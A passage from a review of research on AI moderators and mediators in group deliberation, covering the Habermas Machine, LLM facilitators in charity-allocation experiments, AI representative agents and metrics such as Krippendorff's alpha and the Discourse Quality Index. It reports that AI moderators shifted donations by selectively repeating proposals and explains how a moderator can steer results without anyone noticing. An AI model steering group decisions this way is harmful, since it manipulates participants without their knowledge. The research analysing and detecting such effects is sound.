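| One agent reasoning step by step | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Discussion, then vote | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Discussion until consensus | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Discussion with a prompted judge | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| Discussion with an untrained moderator | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| Discussion with a trained moderator | 57.3% | 60.8% |

The untrained moderator did no better than the unmoderated methods with Llama. With Qwen it scored 3 points higher than they did, but almost all of that gain came from a set of only 83 competition problems. Training the moderator added more than 4 points with both models.

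These comparisons favour the trained moderator in two ways. It was trained on questions with known answers from two of the benchmarks' training sets, while the other methods had no such training. Voting was also a weak baseline, because a vote between two agents can't settle a disagreement. The same model both stops the discussion and gives the answer, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from better timing.

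*SafeTalkCoach* (2026) simulates conversations about health between parents and teenagers. Without a moderator, the conversations ended only after a set number of turns, and a language model rated them as less natural. Removing the moderator lowered the ratings more than simplifying the parent or the teenager did. The ratings measured realism, so they don't show whether moderators lead to better answers.

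### Moderators that push for agreement

*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) varied the moderator's aim. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, playing contrarians who wanted to persuade each other, discussed 100 controversial topics for five rounds each. The moderator was either neutral or a "consensus builder" that prompted them to find common ground. With the consensus builder, fewer discussions ended in low agreement, but the agents' self-reported confidence (about 0.78) and effort did not change. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the outcome by structuring the conversation, without changing how the agents reasoned.

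Self-reports are weak evidence about how a model reasons. The agreement score is also crude, because it measures how similar the wording of the final positions is, and opposite opinions on the same subject can use similar language. In an earlier part of the study, a discussion that Reza describes as polarising still scored 0.77 out of 1. The experiment had no unmoderated condition and did not measure accuracy. It therefore shows that a moderator's instructions can make agents agree more, but not whether the agents reach better conclusions.

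Neither these experiments nor the studies of human groups below compare moderation directly with adversarial debate. The agents in *Meta-Moderator* revise their answers without competing. Reza's contrarians argue to persuade, but both conditions had a moderator and no judge gave a verdict. A direct comparison would use the same models, questions and judge, and vary only whether the agents compete or have a moderator.

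### Moderators in groups of people

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI moderators on 879 people in groups of three. The groups helped decide how to divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The researchers told them that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the donations.

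In the first study, 204 people had a different moderator in each round (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini), and all three models had the same short prompt. In the second study, 675 people had one round without a moderator and two with Gemini. Gemini mainly summarised in one of its rounds and followed a list of common problems and remedies in the other, where it stepped in most often when people agreed too early or gave no reasons.

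The main measure was how much agreement rose during the discussion. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \frac{300\alpha + 100}{4}$$

Chance-level agreement scores 25 on this scale, and negative results count as 0. The moderators did not significantly increase agreement. They may have had little room to do so, since the median score after the first discussion was already 91.1. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and members had few conflicting interests.

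Participants in the second study nevertheless preferred moderated rounds to unmoderated ones by a statistically significant margin. Those who liked the summaries mostly said they gave the discussion structure, while those who liked the other version mostly praised its questions. Both groups also said the moderator made the discussion more inclusive. People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no moderator.

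The measurements don't support the impression of inclusiveness:

| Average per discussion (second study) | No moderator | Summaries | List of problems and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the moderator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in members' number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
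| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The variance, which measures how unequally members took part, barely changed. Participants also didn't report feeling more heard when asked right after each round. They expressed a preference for a moderator only when they compared the rounds at the end. In the first study, Gemini wrote more than four times as many words as the three people combined, and GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as many. Participants liked both models better than Haiku, which wrote less than half as much.

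The moderators also changed where the money went. Compared with unmoderated rounds, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the list-based moderator and 3.8 points less with the summarising moderator. Both differences were statistically significant, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In the first study, Gemini's groups gave relatively more to an animal welfare charity, but that study had no unmoderated rounds for comparison.

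Moderators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, including unusual ones. The transcripts suggest that this caused the shifts by making the numbers more prominent and seemingly more authoritative. The shifts were larger for charities on which people without a moderator differed more. The researchers did not test this explanation by controlling which proposals the moderator repeated. Despite the shift, the women's fund still received $838 overall, slightly more than an equal ninth of the total.

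Parisi and colleagues had no human moderators for comparison. Moderators might help more in longer discussions, or when members hold different information, as in Li and colleagues' hidden profile tasks.

### When people and models would step in

The most common complaint about the summarising moderator was that it interrupted too much. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared ten experts with six open models on when a moderator should step in. The experts and models read six-comment excerpts from online and spoken discussions and rated whether a moderator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing.

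Most experts preferred not to intervene in the large majority of cases. The models chose to intervene much more often, usually to encourage people. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. In the five clearest of these, speakers were exchanging experiences and views without heading towards a conflict. The researchers suspect that the models treated neutral conversation as an opportunity for praise. When the experts disagreed among themselves, they may have been reacting to different parts of an excerpt, such as a polite opening and a hostile reply.

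In a second test, the models had to predict when moderators had spoken in real discussions. Some models nearly always predicted an intervention, while others hardly ever did. Most predicted too many interventions in Wikipedia disputes and too few elsewhere. Small classifiers trained on moderated discussions were more consistent and predicted interventions best on all five datasets, but only 32% to 42% of the interventions they predicted matched a real one.

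Experts and models were both better at recognising when a moderator should stay silent than when one should intervene. The study treats human habits as a guide to good timing, but it did not measure whether interventions improved the discussion. The models were also fairly old, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

### AI agents as ordinary participants

AI systems can also influence a group without a special role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of AI agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants each described the same abstract shape and then saw their partner's description. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the descriptions were at the end.

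| AI agents in the group | Consensus | Who adapted more to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped the group agree on human descriptions. With 8 or 12 agents, neither the people nor the agents fully adopted the other's way of describing the shape, and consensus fell. With 18, the group agreed again, but on the agents' descriptions. Groups with 3 agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "square". People reported less agreement with the final description when there were 18 agents.

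The agents were copies of one model, so they began with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. This gave the group a fixed point to move towards. Consensus fell by another 9.6% when the researchers told 8 agents to hold on to their own wording more firmly, and rose to 0.73 when the researchers used a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round.

People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. With 18 agents this reluctance disappeared, even though people were then less satisfied with the result. The researchers attribute this to pressure to conform.

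The exact proportions are uncertain because the statistics on who adapted appear to come from a single group in each condition, and only six people took part in the group with 18 agents. An abstract shape also has no correct name, so the experiment shows how groups form conventions, not whether AI agents make groups more accurate.

### Steering the process and steering the result

A moderator steers the process when it changes how participants work towards an answer, such as by asking for a source or inviting a quiet member to speak. It steers the result when it makes one answer more likely for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The same type of intervention can do either. Asking both A and B when the city took its measurement improves the process, even though the date favours B, but demanding sources only from A would steer the result.

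A moderator can steer the result without anyone noticing, because each of its actions may look neutral. Suppose three people propose giving a charity 30%, 30% and 0% of a budget. The moderator repeats one of these figures, and anyone who proposed a different one moves a quarter of the way towards it.

| Figure the moderator repeats | Final allocations | Average | Largest difference between members |
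|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 30%, 0% | 20% | 30 points |
| 0% | 22.5%, 22.5%, 0% | 15% | 22.5 points |
| 30% | 30%, 30%, 7.5% | 22.5% | 22.5 points |

Both summaries are accurate and bring the members equally close together, so a measure of agreement would give the two moderators the same score, even though the charity receives 50% more in one case than in the other. Either outcome would look like an ordinary compromise to the members, because they never see the discussion they would have had without the moderator. The moderator can shift the outcome without preferring one, by repeating some proposals more than others.

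Parisi and colleagues could detect such shifts because they compared the average allocations of many groups with and without a moderator. Designers can also check a moderator for AI agents by rerunning a discussion with the same proposals in a different order, or with the participants' positions exchanged, which is similar to Kovařík and Carey's suggestion of swapping the order of speakers in a debate. If the group's decision changes with the order in which the moderator presents the proposals, the moderator is influencing the result.

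## Mediators that draft a statement all sides can accept

A moderator lets the participants write down what they agree on, whereas a mediator drafts the text for them. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground on political questions and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on public argument. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

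### How the Habermas Machine works

The participants never talk to each other. Each deals privately with the mediator, as in the method that human mediators call caucusing. In most of the experiments, groups of about five people considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through seven steps:

1. Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
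2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The machine repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants ranked these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's favourite.
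6. Each participant wrote a critique of the favourite. The machine used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.
7. The participants chose between the first favourite and the revised one.

The predicting model gives each candidate a score $r$ for each person. The developers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using a standard formula for the chance that a person prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$:

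$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If $a$ scores one point higher than $b$, for example, the person should prefer it 73% of the time.

A forum explainer, *Habermas Machine*, reproduces a session about compulsory voting. The winning statement mostly opposed compulsory voting and suggested the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had mentioned. Four of the five participants ended up agreeing that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

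### A small simulated election

The voting rule can decide which statement a group sees. In a made-up example, the city council asks what to do about the bus lane, and the participants are the commuter, the shopkeeper and a cyclist who also uses the lane. The mediator has drafted three statements and predicted how much each person would agree with each one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Commuter | Cyclist | Shopkeeper | Average | Lowest |
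|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane all day | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Keep it in rush hour and allow parking at other times | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Remove the lane | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.7 | 2 |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs, using only the order in which each person ranks them. The all-day lane beats both alternatives by two votes to one, so it wins, even though the shopkeeper likes it least and everyone could accept the rush-hour lane. A rule that picks the highest average would choose the rush-hour lane instead, as would one that picks the highest minimum to protect the least satisfied person.

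An earlier version of the machine combined scores, and its developers tried rules ranging from the average to the minimum. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later assessment of their own work, explains that adding up scores assumes one person's 6 means the same as another's and can reward exaggeration. If the commuter wrote a more extreme opinion and the predicted score for the rush-hour lane fell from 6 to 3, that lane's average would drop to 4.7 and the all-day lane would win. The commuter's ranking would stay the same, so the exaggeration would not affect the Schulze result.

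The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates well, which a language model is likely to produce when it writes 16 drafts. Suppose the model writes two versions of the all-day statement, and the commuter prefers one while the cyclist prefers the other. If the group counted only first choices, these two and the removal statement would tie with one vote each. Under the Schulze method, both versions still beat the other statements by two votes to one, so one of them wins.

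Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of seven, X beats Y by 5 to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3. The Schulze method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 5, which is more than the 4 votes in Z's direct victory over X. X's direct victory over Y also has a strength of 5, compared with 4 for the chain from Y through Z to X, so X wins.

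*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine applies its fairness rule only after the drafts exist, and proposes building fairness into the drafting process. When a group needs a single statement, the method tries to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) addresses the problem that the number of possible statements is practically unlimited, so a group might prefer a statement nobody wrote to all 16 drafts.

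### Statements and changes of mind

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member acting as the mediator. The mediators received instructions and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

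A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. A lead of 12 percentage points over amateurs is modest, and the experiment left out the critique step. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it takes seconds while a person takes several minutes.

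The researchers also asked participants their own positions before and after the session. They measured division as the difference between the share of a group that agreed with a proposal and the share that disagreed, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. After mediation, the score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-to-two split to four to one. In one set of groups, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. By contrast, the AI moderators in Parisi and colleagues' charity groups did not significantly increase agreement, though those groups agreed much more to begin with.

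Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided, so seeing other people's views doesn't explain the change. But these participants could not discuss the opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI does better than an ordinary conversation. Groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the effect comes from mediation in general rather than the AI in particular.

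In the last experiment, 200 people representative of the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and considered nine questions. On five of them, there was some evidence that the views of people in different groups moved in the same direction.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
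| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the others. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant relation between the machine's statements leaning towards a proposal and groups moving towards it. This makes it less likely that a simple bias in the statements caused the shifts, but the assembly had no unmediated groups, so the shifts could have other causes, such as participants taking time to think about the questions.

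### What the election and the critiques add

The researchers compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its components. According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 assessment, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements, so predicting what each person would accept seems to matter more than drafting skill. The predictor had only 1.4 billion parameters, but it predicted rankings better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2024. Current models might do better.

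Critiques also helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of their final choices. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques, but the machine did not use them for some of the statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

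The critiques also gave minorities more influence on the text. The researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and then calculated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions were at $+1$ on the line and the minority's at $-1$, the statement would move from

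$$0.71 - 0.29 = 0.42 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$$

People still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the text gave the minority's view extra weight. Support for the majority's position grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and support for the minority's grew in 20% to 26%. The measure also captures only which side a statement takes, so a statement can score near the middle and still omit the minority's most important reason.

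### Larger groups and strategic participants

Most of the problems that Tessler and colleagues (2026) discuss would get worse as the group gets larger. A mediator that seeks endorsement from thousands of people may write short, bland statements, because every specific claim loses somebody's support. These statements would also be hard to check, because someone would have to read thousands of opinions.

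They suggest combining statements in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would combine the statements of ten tables at a time, then the ten results. Residents could inspect the text at every level and see where a point disappeared. They also suggest having AI systems critique or debate the mediator's statement to help people find its mistakes, which would use adversarial debate to supervise mediation. They report no tests of either idea with the Habermas Machine.

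The simulated election is also only as fair as its predictions. If the model understands some people less well, for example because they write in non-standard English, it may misjudge their rankings even though every vote counts equally. The mediator could show participants their predicted rankings and let them make corrections. Participants could also misstate their opinions to pull the statement towards what they want. The experiments had no real political stakes, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen in an actual negotiation.

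### Consensus as a target

Habermas did not welcome the use of his name. According to a blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misread his theory as claiming that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, explain that in his theory, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but the discussion doesn't have to aim at it or end in it.

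A free exchange of arguments can succeed by showing two sides that their positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this outcome can only be a failure for the Habermas Machine, because its purpose is to produce agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether that agreement includes everyone's moral outlook.

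The developers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion, since people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a range of views. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues proposed statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. In the bus lane example, such a statement might record that everyone wants faster buses but disagrees about how much parking to give up. The developers also stress that people should treat a mediator's text as a proposal and remain free to reject it.

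This answers the objection to mediation in general better than the objection to the machine in the experiments. Its developers trained it, and selected its statements, for endorsement, so it would record a disagreement only if participants were likely to approve of a statement that did so. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes requiring every statement to include a "tension" line that names unresolved conflicts of values. Participants could also trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge clauses that misrepresent them. To test whether an opinion influenced a clause, the system would rewrite the statement without that opinion. The paper presents a design but no experiment.

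### Choices built into the design

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine's supposedly neutral design contains political choices. The developers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate the discussion questions from them, and removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. Participants had no say in the agenda. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could choose its own questions for the machine, so this criticism applies to the experiments more than to the method.

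The article also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it maximises the group's average predicted agreement. This is true of the 2022 predecessor, but the 2024 machine combines rankings using the Schulze method. The broader point still holds, since neither method is neutral and they favour different people in the bus lane example. Tessler and colleagues accept that groups may have different ideas of fairness and see the voting rule as a visible setting that designers could change, for example to give minorities more influence.

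Oleart and Palomo Hernández raise objections that a different voting rule would not resolve. They call the process "deliberation without citizens" because participants never hear or answer each other's arguments. They also object that it bypasses parties, trade unions and social movements, and that a large technology company owns it. The developers reply that privacy protects participants from social pressure, and in their surveys participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the developers acknowledge that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust, which could matter when a group has to carry out its agreement.

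### Whether the agreement is superficial

In "Computation and Deliberation," published in *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra suspects that the machine may find a compromise in wording without resolving the underlying conflict. Sætra notes that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. People may also examine a statement less critically if they consider its AI author neutral.

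Participants' own positions, measured separately from their endorsement of the statement, converged, which is some evidence that more than the wording changed. When asked at the end of each round what best expressed their current view, participants chose the final group statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3%. Yet in 60.3% of rounds, they reported that their view had not changed. Many people therefore seem to have found a statement they could accept without changing their minds. The final survey came immediately after the session, so it's unclear how long the changes lasted.

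### AI representatives that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine needs people to write opinions and read drafts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do most of this work. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns as a memory. It regularly looks through open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It then writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own. The Schulze method selects the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

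Deliberations have no rounds, and people can join at any time. When an agent adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents update their rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of the agent's recent actions to review. By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

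The agents may not represent their users' individual views very well. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the comparison suggests that agents partly fill gaps in their knowledge of users with the language model's default opinions. Fifty such opinions would look like broad agreement among users but would mostly reflect one model's defaults.

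Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented an agent's user better than a baseline did, and how easily a policymaker could act on the statement. The table shows three of the methods.

| Method | Better than baseline: GPT judge | Better than baseline: Claude judge | Actionable (1–5): GPT judge | Actionable (1–5): Claude judge |
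|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes a statement (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The researchers conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly actionable, because specific proposals lose some people's support. This is plausible and matches the worry about bland statements in large groups, but the two judges disagree too much to establish it. The Claude judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as the agents' own and nearly twice as actionable. The researchers also did not ask the users which statement represented them.

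Users' ability to correct their agents is supposed to keep Habermolt accountable, but they rarely use it. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the website and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Correcting an agent's memory affects its future opinions but not its earlier ones, so the most active agents leave their users the most opinions to correct. Users also miss most of the deliberation and may not even know that it took place, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments read a group statement and reconsidered their position.

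### Disputes over values and disputes over facts

Mediation suits the council's decision about the bus lane because no expert can tell the commuter and the shopkeeper how much a parking space is worth to them. They know their own priorities best, so their accepting a proposal is direct evidence that it is acceptable. They don't have to agree on their reasons. The commuter could support the rush-hour lane for its faster buses and the shopkeeper for its midday parking. A mediator can also suggest an option nobody had thought of, as in the session on compulsory voting.

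Endorsement is not evidence that a factual claim is true. The Habermas Machine chooses a statement using only predictions of what each person will prefer, without checking whether it is correct. If all three participants had missed the appendix to the bus report, they could have endorsed a statement that the lane had saved passengers three minutes, and another round of critiques would not have helped unless someone found the date of the first measurement.

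Tessler and colleagues state that their mediator does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Their virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies usually hear. In 2026 they suggested that an AI assistant could inform participants before they write their opinions, using balanced material that people had vetted in advance. This would address the missing facts, but whoever chose the material, or the assistant that selected from it, could influence the result before mediation began.

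## How to measure the quality of a deliberation

People can endorse a false statement after a discussion they found fair, friendly and thorough, so whether the discussion was good depends on what researchers measure.

In an invented example, three residents advise the city council on whether to announce that the bus lane made buses faster. The right advice is no, because the city took its 14-minute measurement during the roadworks. Before and after the discussion, each resident rates the announcement from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Ana starts at 6, Ben at 5 and Cal at 2. Only Cal has read the appendix.

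A moderator encourages them to find common ground and gives each 100 words. Cal mentions the roadworks but not the date of the measurement. Ben calls this a fair objection. Cal thanks him and concedes. All three finish at 6 and rate the discussion 5 out of 5.

### Accuracy, agreement and satisfaction

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. One of the three residents was right before the discussion and none was afterwards, so accuracy fell from 33% to 0%. This is the most direct measure, but it requires an answer key, and a group can be right by luck.

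Agreement looks excellent, since the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from four points to zero. Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two people judge ten claims true or false and differ on one. If both accept four of the other claims and reject five, alpha is about 0.81. If both accept all nine, alpha is 0, because people who nearly always answer "true" would agree this often by chance. If everyone gives the same answer to every question, as in the residents' unanimous verdict, $D_e$ is zero and alpha is undefined.

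Agreement and accuracy sometimes rise together. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), both increased on all five datasets as AI agents discussed how to label texts. But Kim and Mitchell (2026) found in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* that pairs of AI coders were more accurate when their disagreements were intense and stayed unresolved.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. When Shao changed the puzzle so the models could not rely on a memorised answer, the groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

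How much people change their minds is no better a sign of quality. The residents moved by 0, 1 and 4 points, an average of 1.7. If Cal had instead persuaded Ana and Ben to drop to 3, the average move would also have been 1.7, but all three would have been right.

Only participants can report how satisfied they are, and their satisfaction matters if they must live with the decision. These reports can still mislead. In Parisi and colleagues' study, people praised moderators for inclusiveness that did not show up in the measurements. Self-ratings of understanding are also hard to interpret, because a person's rating may fall after they discover how little they know.

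### Participation and evidence

Researchers can measure equality of participation with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone says the same number of words and approaches 1 when one member of a large group does all the talking. For $n$ people who say $x_1, \dots, x_n$ words, with an average of $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The residents' coefficient is 0 because they all said the same number of words. If they had said 200, 50 and 50 words, it would have been 0.33. The maximum is 0.67 for a group of three and rises with group size, so comparisons between groups of different sizes need care.

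*From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The most balanced meeting scored 0.20, while in another the chair spoke 60.5% of the words. Equal speaking time doesn't mean people say what they know, as Cal's 100 words illustrate.

A more informative measure is the share of decisive facts that participants mention. Here the decisive fact is the date, so the residents score 0 out of 1. Researchers should also record whether anyone uses the fact, since a group may hear it and ignore it. In the hidden profile experiments, forcing agents to disclose everything raised accuracy sharply. But this measure requires researchers to know in advance which facts matter, which is nearly as demanding as having an answer key.

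### The Discourse Quality Index

Researchers can also score what people say. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index for this, based on Habermas's theory. Coders divide a debate into speeches and score only the parts that contain a demand, a proposal about what should or should not be done.

Suppose Ben speaks without interruption. He says that Cal's proposal to wait is sensible and the roadworks are a fair objection. He argues that news of shorter trips will get people out of their cars and reduce traffic across the city. He adds that it will help bus passengers, who have been very patient, plan their journeys. He suggests announcing the result now and publishing a follow-up next year.

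| Component | Codes | What earns the highest code | Ben's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | Speaking without a disruptive interruption | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | Two complete links between a demand and a reason | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | An appeal to the common good | 2 |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | A positive remark about the people a policy would help | 2 |
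| Respect for demands | 0–2 | A positive remark about someone else's proposal | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging and valuing an opposing argument | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | A compromise that fits the current agenda | 2 |

If coders add up the highest code for each component, Ben scores 15 out of 15 even though he recommends the wrong decision. Asking when the city took the first measurement would have done more for the discussion than Ben's whole speech, but someone who asked only that would get no score, because a clarifying question contains no demand.

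Steenbergen and colleagues build their index from whichever of the seven components vary and correlate with each other in a particular debate. They tested it on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons. Nobody offered a compromise, so every speech scored 0 for constructive politics and they left that component out. Their three-part index averaged 3.98 out of 6. This kind of total is useful for comparing speeches within a debate, but it doesn't show failings that all the speeches share.

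Two of the index's developers separately coded the 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements. A third of these judgements concerned features that were the same in every speech. On the rest, the coders agreed 87.2% of the time. Agreement was lowest for the level of justification, at 73.2%. These are good results, though people who didn't design the index might find it harder to apply.

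Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index ignores sincerity, tone of voice and the substance of arguments. Bächtiger and Lindell add that research has not established which scores count as high or low quality. Shizgal and colleagues object that interruptions count only if a speaker complains about them.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) criticises the Discourse Quality Index for measuring good procedure without checking whether people weigh the relevant considerations. Its alternative, the Deliberative Reason Index, uses surveys instead of transcripts. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few options. In an Australian citizens' jury on a rainforest road's future, one statement was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and the options ranged from closing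 the road to paving it.

For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the statements match and how closely their rankings of the options match. The index is high if these two correlations are similar. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes it as

$$DRI = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of pairs, $C_i$ and $P_i$ are person $i$'s ratings and rankings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's answers. The shopkeeper and the commuter could disagree about both the issue and what to do, and still get a perfect score. If the correlation between their ratings is $-0.5$ and the correlation between their rankings is also $-0.5$, the difference is zero and the index is 1. The index measures how closely people's disagreements about what to do match their disagreements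 about the issue.

In the invented discussion, all three residents end up ranking the options the same way, so every correlation between rankings is 1. If Cal was persuaded, the correlations between their ratings might all be 0.9. The average difference is 0.1, and the index is 0.8. If Cal gave way but still thinks the roadworks explain the shorter trips, his ratings might have a correlation of only 0.3 with Ana's and Ben's. The differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.5, and the index falls to 0. The index can therefore detect agreement without shared reasons, but only if Cal answers the survey honestly. It can't detect a false belief that everyone shares.

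Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in the vast majority of them. The increase depended most on group-building at the start, which encouraged participants to follow the norms of deliberation.

The two approaches can give very different results, as they did in Flechtner's study of groups of five AI agents. The study covered 1,980 runs, including 660 without discussion for comparison. On an automated measure related to the Discourse Quality Index, AI discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4, nearly the same as the 2.98 for people. But even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the Deliberative Reason Index by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in human citizens' assemblies. The confidence interval for the AI gain included zero.

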